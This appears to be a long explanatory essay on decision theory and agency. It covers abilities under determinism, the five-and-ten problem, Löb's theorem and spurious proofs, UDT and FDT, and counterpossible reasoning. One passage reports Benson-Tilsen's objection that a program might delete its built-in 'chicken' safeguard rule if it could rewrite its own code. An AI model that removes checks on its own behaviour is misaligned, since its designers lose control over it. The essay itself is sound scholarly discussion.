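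Lewis had also simply assumed that the judge was able to raise her hand. In 2000 he tried to justify the assumption in an outline for a paper he did not live to write. Like Lehrer, he rejected the conditional analysis. One of his cases is a stammerer who is able to say "hello" but would fail if he tried too hard. Lewis proposed instead that someone is able to perform a basic action if and only if there is no obstacle to it. By an obstacle he meant something that would cause her not to do it and that "would not go away if things were just a little different". He thought that a preference against an act is sometimes an obstacle and sometimes not.

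This offers a way to distinguish the judge from Lehrer's man. A slight change in the courtroom might have led the judge to raise her hand, whereas a deep aversion to red candy would survive most small changes. By the same test, two programs that both take the $5 may differ in ability. One has a scoring error so small that a slightly different input would have reversed the result. In the other, every branch of the code leads to the $5, so only that program has an obstacle to doing otherwise.

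What counts as "a little different" depends on who is asking and why, and Lewis seems to have accepted this. In an earlier paper he observed that he could speak Finnish in one sense, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it, while an ape could not. In another sense he could not speak it either, because he had never learned the language. Beebee and colleagues read the outline the same way. On that reading, "the program can take the $10" is true relative to the facts about the arm and the table, and false relative to facts that include the code. A decision theorist using this account still needs a reason to hold the arm and the table fixed while letting the code vary.

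### Open as far as the agent knows

Perhaps an agent only needs to regard several acts as open, whether or not it is able to do each of them. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* reports that nearly everyone in the free-will debate agrees that deliberation involves some belief in one's own freedom, though they disagree about what the belief is. Van Inwagen takes it to be the belief that each act under consideration is possible for the agent, in a sense that determinism rules out. On this view, a determinist who deliberates contradicts himself. Van Inwagen writes that anyone who rejects free will is condemned to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

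Van Inwagen's own example in *Metaphysics* (2009) suggests a weaker reading. John is deliberating about whether to leave a room and doesn't know that someone has locked the door. He can't leave, but he can still deliberate about leaving. If he heard the lock click, he would stop deliberating. Believing in determinism is different, because John would still not know which acts are ruled out.

Kapitan develops this weaker reading. He imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. A companion asks whether he can take either branch, and the hiker says that he can, depending on which he chooses. He can't yet tell which he will take, and he knows of nothing that will cause him to take one rather than the other. According to Kapitan, the hiker presumes that his choice is effective, meaning that he would take the left path if and only if he chose to. He also presumes that taking it is contingent,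 meaning that it is not settled whether he will.

Kapitan uses another example to argue that the hiker needs both. Nadia is in an ice cream shop and believes that she would eat chocolate if she chose to, but she dislikes the taste and knows that it would give her a horrible rash. She has concluded that these facts will cause her not to choose it. She no longer treats chocolate as an option, although her choice would be effective.

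The dispute with van Inwagen is about the meaning of "contingent". Kapitan calls an act contingent relative to a set of conditions *S* when *S* entails neither that the agent will perform it nor that he won't. For van Inwagen, *S* contains the whole past and present together with the laws of nature, and no act of a deterministic agent is contingent relative to that. *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, by Baker, reports that for Kapitan *S* contains whatever the agent believes at the time. A hiker who accepts determinism believes that something already settles which path he will take. His beliefs entail neither that he will go left nor that he will go right, so both paths are open and he is not inconsistent.

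*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* compares this account with those of David Velleman and Jenann Ismael, some of which aim to explain a feeling of openness more than a belief in it. The defenders claim only that deliberation makes sense to the person doing it, which doesn't require the appearance of openness to be true. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* adopts Derk Pereboom's definition of deliberation as an active mental process aimed at figuring out what to do from among incompatible alternatives, and a deterministic agent can engage in such a process.

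Kapitan's definition must be applied carefully when the agent is a program with a full description of its own code. "I take the $5" follows from that description together with the input, even if the program has not worked this out. If every logical consequence of the program's beliefs could close an option, the program would have no open options from the start. So only conclusions the program has actually drawn can count as closing an option.

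### "Could" as a label in a search

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, argues that an agent cannot have concluded what it will do before it deliberates. He begins with simple planning programs. The programmer supplies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and the program searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. One method is to work forward, keeping a growing list of states that the program has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the list without driving anywhere.

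The program labels its actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have no plans to search through. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains keep a similar list of reachable states, and that the feeling of being able to reach a state is how it feels to have that state on the list. People then mistake the label "reachable" for a feature of the world. When they hear that physics is deterministic, they conclude that all actions except one are impossible, which seems to contradict their sense of having a choice.

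On this account the program could take the $10, because its search includes a path from that action to having ten dollars. A decision algorithm can't skip evaluating such paths and just print the only output it is capable of producing, because it identifies that output by comparing several. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, had proposed a similar account, in which a deterministic mechanism makes the choice and uses a non-deterministic theory of the world to generate the alternatives.

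Yudkowsky accepts, though it sounds strange, that a man with no wish to die can truthfully say he could jump off a cliff, even if it is physically impossible that he will because his brain will never select the jump. In "I could have a heart attack at any time", "could" instead expresses a probability, since nobody can have a heart attack whenever he wants to.

One commenter on the post objected that someone ignorant of astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit, and that someone who had learned astronomy might still say that Mars could be anywhere "if it wanted to", meaning only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. The comparison is unfair to Yudkowsky's account, because Mars does not represent other positions, compare them and move accordingly. Another commenter noted that people never consider most of the things they could do. To count those acts as possible,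 the account has to include states that the search would reach if it ran longer, so it no longer describes only what the agent has found.

Lehrer's man raises a further problem for Yudkowsky's account. If taking a red candy is one of the man's basic actions, it is reachable, so the account implies that he could take one. Yudkowsky can accept this, as he does for the cliff. But then his "could" is weaker than the ordinary word, because people don't ordinarily say that a man who is unable to touch the bowl could take a candy from it.

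### Agents that already know what they will do

All these accounts of openness depend on the agent not yet knowing what it will do. Suppose that before the program compares the bills, a trustworthy source tells it that it will take the $5. On Kapitan's definition, taking the $10 is then no longer an option. Isaac Levi drew the same conclusion about Sam, a man deciding whether to give up his wallet. If Sam is certain that he won't, then handing it over "is not possible as far as he is concerned".

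Levi's stronger thesis, that deliberation crowds out prediction, rules out assigning any probability to one's own options, not just certainty. Certainty obviously leaves nothing to decide, but it is less obvious why 70% confidence would. As Baker reports, Levi argued that a rational agent who assigns probabilities to her options must give each of them either 0 or 1. If so, she can't predict her own choice tentatively. Wlodek Rabinowicz criticized the argument in 2002, and Levi replied in 2007.

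Joyce thinks that a deliberating agent sometimes has to predict her own acts. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) works through an example adapted from Andy Egan. A woman has a gun aimed at a king. Killing him would bring a golden age, worth 10 to her. If she shoots and misses, the king will have her tortured, which is worth −10. Not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. The lesion also gives most of them the nerve to shoot, and 70% of them do, compared with 10% of people without it. People without the lesion never miss. The woman thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the lesion.

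By CDT's formula, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so it looks better than not shooting. But her preference for shooting is evidence that she will shoot, and people who shoot usually have the lesion. If she became certain that she would shoot, her confidence that she had the lesion would rise to 75%, and shooting would be worth −5, which is worse than not shooting. If she became certain that she would not shoot, her confidence that she had the lesion would fall to 12.5%, and shooting would be worth 7.5, which is better than not shooting.

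Joyce answers that she should keep revising her predictions and evaluations together until they stop changing. This happens when she thinks it 50% likely that she has the lesion. Shooting and not shooting are then both worth 0, and she may rationally do either. How likely she thinks she is to shoot depends on how she understands her own freedom. If she holds that her chance of shooting without the lesion is only 10%, however inclined she feels, she ends up thinking she is 40% likely to shoot. Joyce connects this view with compatibilism. If she treats her choice as unrestricted by those statistics, she ends up at 60%. He leans toward the compatibilist version but admits he has no principled argument for it.

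This is a good reply to the claim that any probability prevents deliberation. An agent who refused to predict herself would ignore evidence about what shooting would cause, and would act on the misleading value of 4. It is much less of a reply about certainty. In one rule that Joyce uses as an illustration, where all the values are positive, the new probability of an act A is

$$P_{t+1}(A) = P_t(A)\times\frac{U_t(A)}{U_t(\text{status quo})}.$$

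Here *U* is causal expected utility, and the status quo is its average over everything the agent might do. An act that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however good it is. A program that began certain it would leave the $10 could never come to take it by deliberating this way, even though CDT would still assign a higher value to taking it.

### Could an omniscient being deliberate?

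The extreme case is a being that knows everything, including everything it will ever do. Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, sets out an argument of Kapitan's that God cannot be both omniscient and an agent. In simplified form:

1. God is ignorant of nothing.
2. God is an agent.
3. An agent must at some time come to intend an act.
4. Nobody can come to intend an act that is not open to them.
5. An act is open only to someone who doesn't know whether they will do it.

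Steps 2 to 5 imply that God is ignorant of something, which contradicts step 1. Hunt rejects step 3. He argues that when he takes an umbrella on his way out, his act is intentional because it depends on such things as his belief that it is raining and his wish to stay dry, whether or not he acquired the intention at a particular time. He also rejects step 5. In later work that Baker discusses, he objects that believing one will do something is no reason to believe one is powerless to do anything else, an inference that fatalists mistakenly make.

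Baker defends a narrower principle, that an agent cannot rationally deliberate about an act when she is certain, on grounds other than deliberation, that she will perform it. Someone who has decided to mow the lawn knows that she will mow it, but the principle doesn't apply because her knowledge came from deliberation. It does apply to certainty based on a brain scan or an oracle. Knowledge from such other sources need not rule out deliberation if it falls short of certainty. A writer who knows from experience that he never finishes papers without a deadline can still sensibly think about finishing this one, which might be the exception. An omniscient being would be certain about everything on grounds other than deliberation. Baker replies to Hunt that, given plausible constraints on how intentions must fit with beliefs, a perfectly rational being of this kind would have to reason like a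 fatalist.

The conclusion matters outside theology because some philosophers, such as Michael Smith, hold that what a person has most reason to do is whatever a perfectly rational and omniscient version of her would do or advise. If Baker is right, no such adviser is possible. But an agent that cannot deliberate may still know which act is best. Hunt mentions that Descartes accepted that someone who always saw clearly what was true and good would not need to deliberate. So the program's certainty that it will take the $5 may end its deliberation while the $10 remains the better choice.

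Not every agent could be in this position. Ismael points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that even in a deterministic world, someone could build a device that does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts to it, so nobody can truthfully tell it what it will do. A program that wants money may likewise take the $10 when told that it will take the $5, which would make the prediction false. So the prediction can be true only of a program that hears it and takes the $5 anyway.

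### Whether ignorance makes advice sound

The accounts based on ability and on knowledge give different answers in several of these cases.

| Case | Would the agent do the act if it chose to? | Does the agent know that it will not? |
|---|---|---|
| John leaving the locked room | No | No |
| The program taking the $10, before it has compared the bills | Yes | No |
| The program taking the $10, after learning that it will take the $5 | Yes | Yes |
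| Nadia eating chocolate ice cream | Yes | Yes |

John's ignorance makes it reasonable for him to think about leaving, and perhaps to try the handle, but it doesn't make "you should leave" good advice from a friend who knows about the lock. She should tell him about the lock, or suggest that he call for help. So an agent can sensibly deliberate about an action he doesn't know is impossible, but his ignorance doesn't make it sound to recommend that action. Someone who has read the program's code is in the same position as John's friend. If the $10 were an option only because of the program's ignorance, her advice to take it would be no better than telling John to leave.

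Her advice seems better than that because the program would get the $10 if it chose the $10, whereas John would not get out if he chose to leave. The appeal to knowledge therefore depends on something like the conditional analysis, and it has the same problem with Lehrer's man, whose choice would also be effective but who cannot make it. Lewis's test may distinguish some programs from others, but it does not help a program whose every branch leads to the $5.

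The conditional analysis also leaves open what else would be true if the program took the $10, such as whether it would be working properly or malfunctioning.

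## How a program evaluates actions it will not take

A chess program lists the legal moves, estimates how well each would turn out, and plays the one with the highest estimate. Scheduling software works in much the same way, and people roughly do too. Rivers and thermostats also affect the world, but they don't compare possible acts. A procedure like the chess program's is a could/would/should algorithm, which needs a list of acts the agent could perform, an estimate of the payoff each would bring, and a rule that the agent should perform the act with the highest estimate.

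If the agent is deterministic, all but one of these estimates describe a world that will never exist, and if it is also a program, that world contradicts its own code. A deterministic agent goes through a single fixed series of movements, some of which people call "considering the alternatives", so we can't explain why the algorithm works by saying that the agent really has several options and picks the best. But the estimates can't be arbitrary, since a chess program with made-up payoffs would play terribly. Useful estimates must have some property that made-up ones lack, and it is hard to say what that property is when both kinds describe impossible events.

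The puzzle also suggests a reply to step 3 of the dilemma. If evaluating impossible acts is part of how a program chooses, doing so needn't be incoherent, and the acts' impossibility is a technical problem. Researchers need a definition of "what would happen if the program took the $10" that the program can apply to a world containing itself. The correct answer is obviously that it would get $10, but several natural definitions give a different one.

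### Conditional probability and rare accidents

EDT uses the simplest definition, conditional probability, which requires dividing by zero when a program is certain that it will not perform an act. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own code already knows what it will do, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges the same gap in its design for an AI system that answers hypothetical questions. If the hypothesis contradicts the system's data, any probability could appear valid.

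Artificial doubt gives every action a nonzero probability, but Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray case remains a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray damages it, which happens one time in a million. If damaged, it takes the $10 and needs a $100 repair. Since the program takes the $10 only when damaged, EDT values the $10 at 10 − 100 = −90 and the $5 at 5. Making cosmic rays rarer would not change these values. The undamaged program therefore keeps taking the $5, so it never observes what it would get by taking the $10 without damage.

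In a remedy called epsilon-exploration, the program occasionally takes each act at random. If it takes the $10 at random one time in a thousand, damage causes only about a thousandth of the cases where it takes the $10, and the value of the $10 rises to about 9.90. Demski and Garrabrant add that the program must be unable to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest that an agent that is too sure which act it will take should take a different one.

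But the results of a random act may differ from the results of the same act done routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may be unable to predict a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing pays. If it then stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

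### A valid proof that taking the $10 pays nothing

A program could avoid probabilities by acting on proofs. Suppose it has its own source code and that of its surroundings, and reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. The surroundings are simple: they pay $5 if the program takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, the program spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of this form:

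"If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*."

The program takes the $5 if it finds such a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it will always take the $5, even though one would not expect a proof that the $5 pays more.

The explanation depends partly on what "if" means in formal logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The statement is therefore true whenever P is false. When the program takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get $0" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars" are both true.

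It also depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove that *if P has a proof, then P is true*. Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", Demski and Garrabrant write it as

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

By Löb's theorem, a reliable system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising, because one might expect such a system to be able to prove this about any statement. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when P is a contradiction, the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: axioms that prove their own consistency also prove a contradiction.

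Now let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the program finds this proof, or another in which *x* is greater than *y*, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of P has a false "if" part and is also true.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
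6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the two pieces of source code, so Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion in step 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
8. The program finds a proof and takes the $5.

The argument begins by supposing that P has a proof, but it is not circular, because Löb's theorem removes the need for this supposition. P is also true, since the program does take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a "spurious proof". More computation would not help the program, because the proof contains no mistake.

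Löb's theorem in this form does not limit the length of proofs, but the program searches for only a limited time. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches and applies it to two copies of a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. If a proof exists, each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes the proved statement true. By Critch's version of the theorem, a proof therefore exists, and once the length limit is high enough, both copies find it and cooperate, so the self-fulfilling reasoning has a good result here. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) even presents provability as a genuine framework for asking what an opponent would do in response to a given act.

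The program in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 if its search succeeds and the $10 by default. To remove this asymmetry, Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that looks for any proof of what each act pays and then takes the act that pays more. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. However, someone could rewrite the environment so that it pays the same amounts but is harder to analyze. Proofs of the true payoffs would then be longer, while the spurious proof would stay about as short as before, so the program might find it first.

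Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how a program's search order can determine which act it takes. His programs test possible payoffs for each act one at a time, in an order they know. Suppose a program's first test for the $10 is whether taking it pays $0, and its first test for the $5 is whether taking it pays $5. On Benson-Tilsen's analysis, it takes the $5. If it instead tests the highest possible payoff for each act first, it takes the $10.

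Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if a program is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

### Doing whatever one can prove one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a strange rule to prevent spurious proofs: if you can prove that you will not do an act, do it. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds the rule into a program that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT. The program works in three steps:

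1. If the axioms prove that it will not perform some act, it performs that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each act.
3. It performs the act with the highest payoff.

The program can use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop. The program can learn whether a proof exists by asking the oracle whether a search for that proof would stop.

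To see how the rule helps, suppose the axioms proved "if I take the $10, I get $0". They also prove "if I take the $10, I get $10", which follows from the code of the surroundings alone. The program can't get both amounts, so the axioms would prove that it does not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and the axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms prove only truths, $10 is the only payoff they prove for taking the $10. By the same reasoning, $5 is the only payoff they prove for taking the $5, so the program takes the $10.

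The rule never makes the program do anything foolish. The program would burn both bills if it could prove that it won't, but no such proof exists. Benson-Tilsen's search that starts with the highest payoff works in a similar way. If the program could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking it brings the highest possible payoff. It would find that proof first and take the $10.

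If the axioms prove a payoff for every act, Slepnev's program takes the act with the highest payoff. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the prediction comes from running the same code. But the program needs a halting oracle, which no real computer has, and it gives up if any act lacks a provable payoff. The argument also assumes that everything the axioms prove is true. This can't be proved from the axioms themselves, so the program cannot prove that the rule protects it.

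Benson-Tilsen objects that the program seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. A program could immediately perform any act it assigns a probability of zero, but in one framework he considers, this might only raise the probability to an infinitely small number.

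The rule gives some meaning to the supposition that the program takes the $5. The axioms don't prove that it won't, so there is a mathematical structure that satisfies them all and in which the program takes the $5. In some of these structures, it does so because something that passes for a proof that it won't has triggered the rule. This is uncomfortably similar to the cosmic ray, since the program evaluates the $5 by considering worlds in which its own safeguard misfires. That does no harm here, because the bill is worth $5 however the program comes to take it.

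A simpler approach would be to identify the spurious conditionals and ignore them. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested rejecting "if P, then Q" whenever the easiest way to prove it is to prove that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that he could make this test fail by choosing axioms that make some proofs longer than others.

### Setting the output in a graph

Other researchers define "if the program took the $10" by changing the output directly. Judea Pearl's causal graphs provide the standard method, and CDT can use it. Each node stands for one feature of the situation, and arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate taking the $10, one deletes the arrows into the node for the act, sets that node to "take the $10", and follows the remaining arrows to the payoff. The program's code no longer determines the act in the altered graph, so there is no contradiction and no division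 by zero. This method gives the right values, 10 and 5.

The method needs a graph in which the act is a single node, but an accurate description of a computer would be in terms of transistors. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat if it computes too much. A graph that leaves out the transistors has no obvious way to represent this danger.

Copies of the agent cause more trouble. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider two identical deterministic agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent cooperates. Changing one agent's act in a causal graph leaves the other's act alone, so *p* stays the same:

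- Cooperate: 2*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- Defect: 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

CDT therefore recommends defecting. But identical agents cannot act differently, so two of the four outcomes in this calculation are impossible.

Soares and Fallenstein's graph for UDT adds a node for the output of the algorithm that both agents run, with arrows to both acts. Setting this node to "cooperate" gives each agent a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives each 1, so UDT recommends cooperating. This means evaluating a counterpossible, because the algorithm has only one output and one of the two settings gives it a different one.

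Nobody has a general method for constructing such graphs. The method would have to recognize when two programs run the same algorithm, even if they are in different programming languages or the code of one is disguised. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A person can draw the right graph by adding a node for chance, but it is unclear how a program would work out that the graph needs this node.

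Even with a graph, it is unclear how far a change should spread. Suppose another agent bases its decisions on an imperfect model of the algorithm, or runs an algorithm that tends to give the same answers without referring to the first one. Changing the first algorithm's output might or might not change the other agent's. Settling this requires knowing how altering one mathematical fact would affect others. FDT has the same gap. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes when supposing that a function has a different output.

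*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) avoids impossible suppositions by changing the agent's decision theory instead of its output. An agent could have had a different theory, so supposing that it did creates no contradiction. The paper compares how well an agent would do in Newcomb's problem if its theory were set to CDT or to EDT. The result depends on how much the agent's theory influences the prediction, which could be anywhere from not at all to completely. But this measures how good it is to have a certain theory, while a program choosing between two bills has to work out what would happen if it took each one.

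### Searching for a proof of the best outcome

Soares and Fallenstein's other method treats the surroundings as a program that contains the agent, and it doesn't need a graph. Proofs about this program can show what follows from the agent's output, wherever copies of the agent are. The method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks whether any act provably leads to each one, and returns the first act that does.

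For the two identical agents, the best outcome is 3. There is no proof that either action leads to 3, because both agents would choose the same action and get 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. The method then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate".

The method works when an agent applies it to its own choice, because starting with the best outcome protects the agent from spurious proofs. It can fail badly when applied to another program's choice. Suppose someone uses it to advise a program whose entire code is "take the $5", and the method considers burning both bills, taking the $5 and taking the $10, in that order. It first checks whether burning the bills provably leads to the best outcome, $10. The axioms imply that the program won't burn them, so "if it burns the bills, it gets $10" is provable because its "if" part is provably false.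 The method therefore recommends burning both bills.

Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs "Low", although "Med" would be better and "High" best. The method may identify "Med" as the program's best action. They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose "High", and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

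The adviser here is in the position the dilemma describes, since she can read the code and wants to evaluate acts the program will not perform. Proof search cannot help her compare those acts, because it can prove that each leads to the best outcome.

The method also requires a halting oracle, and it cannot rank acts whose outcomes depend on chance without using probabilities given the agent's output, which brings back the division by zero. It can also do badly because it predicts too well, as in a game of Slepnev's that Soares and Fallenstein describe. A person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person expects the program to predict his number, so he writes 9. The program predicts this, and its best reply is to write 1.

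### Logics for impossible suppositions

Philosophers have studied counterpossibles for reasons unrelated to programs. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every counterpossible is true because no possible world makes its "if" part true and the rest false. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false, but the standard theory makes both true.

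Timothy Williamson defends this result because it preserves a strong logic. But the result is useless for choosing between acts, since it implies both that the program would get $0 if it output "take the $10" and that it would get $10. Soares and Fallenstein give an example that supports treating counterpossibles differently. Mathematicians do not know whether P = NP, which roughly means that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If they found that P = NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. This conditional still seems good even if someone later proves that P = NP is false.

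Daniel Nolan's solution adds impossible worlds, in which the "if" part of a counterpossible can be true. Huang and Wen divide these worlds into two groups. In the first, classical logic still holds but some deeper necessity fails. For example, gold has atomic number 50 in one such world, and one can still infer that it would be a metal. In the second group, the rules of logic fail too, so "A" may be true while "A or B" is false.

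A logic like this can treat "if the program output 'take the $10', it would get $0" as false, but it does not settle whether the statement is false. That depends on which impossible worlds are relevant to the supposition, and the model's builder decides this. A program would still need a rule for choosing these worlds, and UDT's graphs do not provide one either.

Löb's theorem depends on assumptions that one could weaken. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences about themselves, and offers two replacements. A logic in which Löb's theorem fails might block step 7 of the five-and-ten argument. But if that logic still treats a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false, a program that has worked out that it will not take the $10 can still prove that taking it pays nothing.

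### Agents that predict or simulate themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. Such an agent assigns a probability to each of many possible universes that include it, and favors universes that are simpler to describe. It uses EDT and will cooperate with an identical copy, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates.

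This approach can give a value to an act that one universe rules out, provided that the agent takes the act in another universe it considers possible. When the agent supposes that it takes the act, it becomes confident that it is in that other universe. The risk is that the two universes also differ in other ways, as when taking the $10 showed that the program was damaged. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate if the true universe is among those it considers. Their proof is less helpful for an act the agent never performs, because the agent never sees the result.

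*From Actions to Obligations* (2026), a work in the logic of action, takes a simpler approach by modeling an agent who simulates each available act before committing to one. The model doesn't mark any act as the one that actually happens, because all are "equally actual as part of a simulation". The agent can compare the acts without contradiction, but only because someone has already specified the effects of each one.

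### Whether there are correct counterfactuals

An outside observer can easily see that taking the $10 pays more in the five-and-ten problem, because she thinks of the situation as having a gap into which she could put different programs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most of the work in solving the problem is separating the agent from the rest of the world in this way. An agent inside the world cannot directly observe how its surroundings depend on its act. Demski and Garrabrant therefore ask whether people are fooling themselves, and whether "correct" counterfactuals exist. Soares and Fallenstein likewise say it is unclear whether questions about the effects of a contradictory supposition are meaningful.

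Demski and Garrabrant don't think calling counterfactuals an invention of the agent would settle the matter, because intelligent agents do *something* that works when they make decisions. A person who knows she will take the $10 may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", when asked what would have to be true for her to take the $5. Her answer does no harm, because she still sees that taking the $5 would be worse. The program in the five-and-ten problem makes an absurd prediction about taking the $10, which is the better act, so it never takes the $10.

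In simple cases, a program can evaluate actions as the observer does. Benson-Tilsen notes that if the payoff depends only on which act an agent performs, a program could work out what *any* program that took the $10 would get. The answer is $10, and finding it requires no impossible supposition, since other programs do take the $10. He doesn't rely on this method, because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognize copies of themselves. But it is enough to show that the program that takes the $5 gets less than another program would get in its place.

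## The view that the theory judges choices or designs agents

An observer can judge that the program chose badly when it took the $5, without expecting it to act on her judgment. Similarly, a chess commentator can call a computer's move a blunder even if the computer had no time to find a better one. Some philosophers think a decision theory's recommendations are verdicts of this kind. Functional decision theorists think a recommendation concerns the whole function that produces an agent's acts, including what it would output in situations the agent never faces. On either view, a theory can sensibly recommend an act that the agent cannot perform now.

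### Standards and methods

A criterion of rightness is a standard for which acts are rational, but not a method for finding them. A decision procedure is a method an agent uses to reach its decisions. Ben Garfinkel, in *Realism and Rationality* (2019), blames confusion between the two for some of the disagreement between academic decision theorists and researchers who study AI. He later gave them separate labels. R_CDT is the claim, which may be true or false, that a decision is rational only if it can be expected to cause the best results. P_CDT is a procedure that a programmer could install in a machine, and it outputs only decisions that are rational according to R_CDT.

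Utilitarians have long used the same distinction. They hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but few think people should calculate happiness before every act. The calculations take time, and people distrust a friend who recalculates before keeping each promise. So by the utilitarian standard, people may do better to follow simple rules, such as keeping their promises.

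If CDT is a criterion of rightness, step 3 of the dilemma is less threatening. R_CDT implies that the program that takes the $5 chose irrationally, and this verdict can be correct even if the program could not have used it. A defender of the dilemma may object that calling a choice irrational implies that the agent should have chosen differently. Garfinkel considers a similar argument about an agent whose procedure leads it to take one box. Given determinism, the agent could not have taken both boxes, so it seems there is no sense in which it should have. He replies that an agent running P_CDT could not have taken only one box either, so the argument, if it works, counts equally against every criterion of rightness.

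Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees with Garfinkel about Newcomb's problem but also rejects this argument. He thinks it would be odd to say that a decision stops being a decision because something determines it.

The criterion view assumes that there are facts about what agents should do. Supporters of CDT and EDT agree about how much money each kind of agent will earn in Newcomb's problem but disagree about which choice is rational. Garfinkel points out that if there are no facts about what agents should do, neither theory is correct. He is sympathetic to the view that such facts exist but admits that it is hard to say what they are or how people could come to know them.

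### Surgery before the prediction

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong. Before it makes its prediction, a surgeon offers the agent a free operation that would commit her to taking only the closed box. Garfinkel uses this case to show that sometimes no available series of acts follows all of CDT's advice.

CDT recommends the operation. Having it would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the closed box, so it is worth 1,000,000. If the agent refuses, she expects to follow CDT and take both boxes. The predictor will foresee this and leave the closed box empty, so refusing is worth 1,000.

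When she later stands in front of the boxes, CDT recommends taking both, as it always does in Newcomb's problem.

| Operation | Boxes taken | Result | Advice that she disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both | Impossible | None |
| Yes | Closed box only | $1,000,000 | To take both boxes |
| No | Both | $1,000 | To have the operation |
| No | Closed box only | $1,000,000 | Both pieces of advice |

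The only series that follows all the advice is impossible, because she would have to take both boxes after an operation that prevents her from doing so, and the predictor would have to be wrong.

This result depends on counting two-boxing as an option after the operation. Philosophers who restrict options to acts within the agent's power can say that she has only one option left. CDT then recommends taking only the closed box, and she follows all its advice. That answer is plausible if the operation works like a lock on her arm. It is less plausible if the operation changes her preferences or habits, because she would still take both boxes if she chose to. On the conditional analysis of ability, that means she can take both boxes, although she certainly won't.

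### Parfit's defense of self-effacing theories

R_CDT is self-effacing, because it sometimes tells agents not to decide by following it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory of rational choice can recommend becoming irrational without being confused, although such a recommendation might seem to refute the theory.

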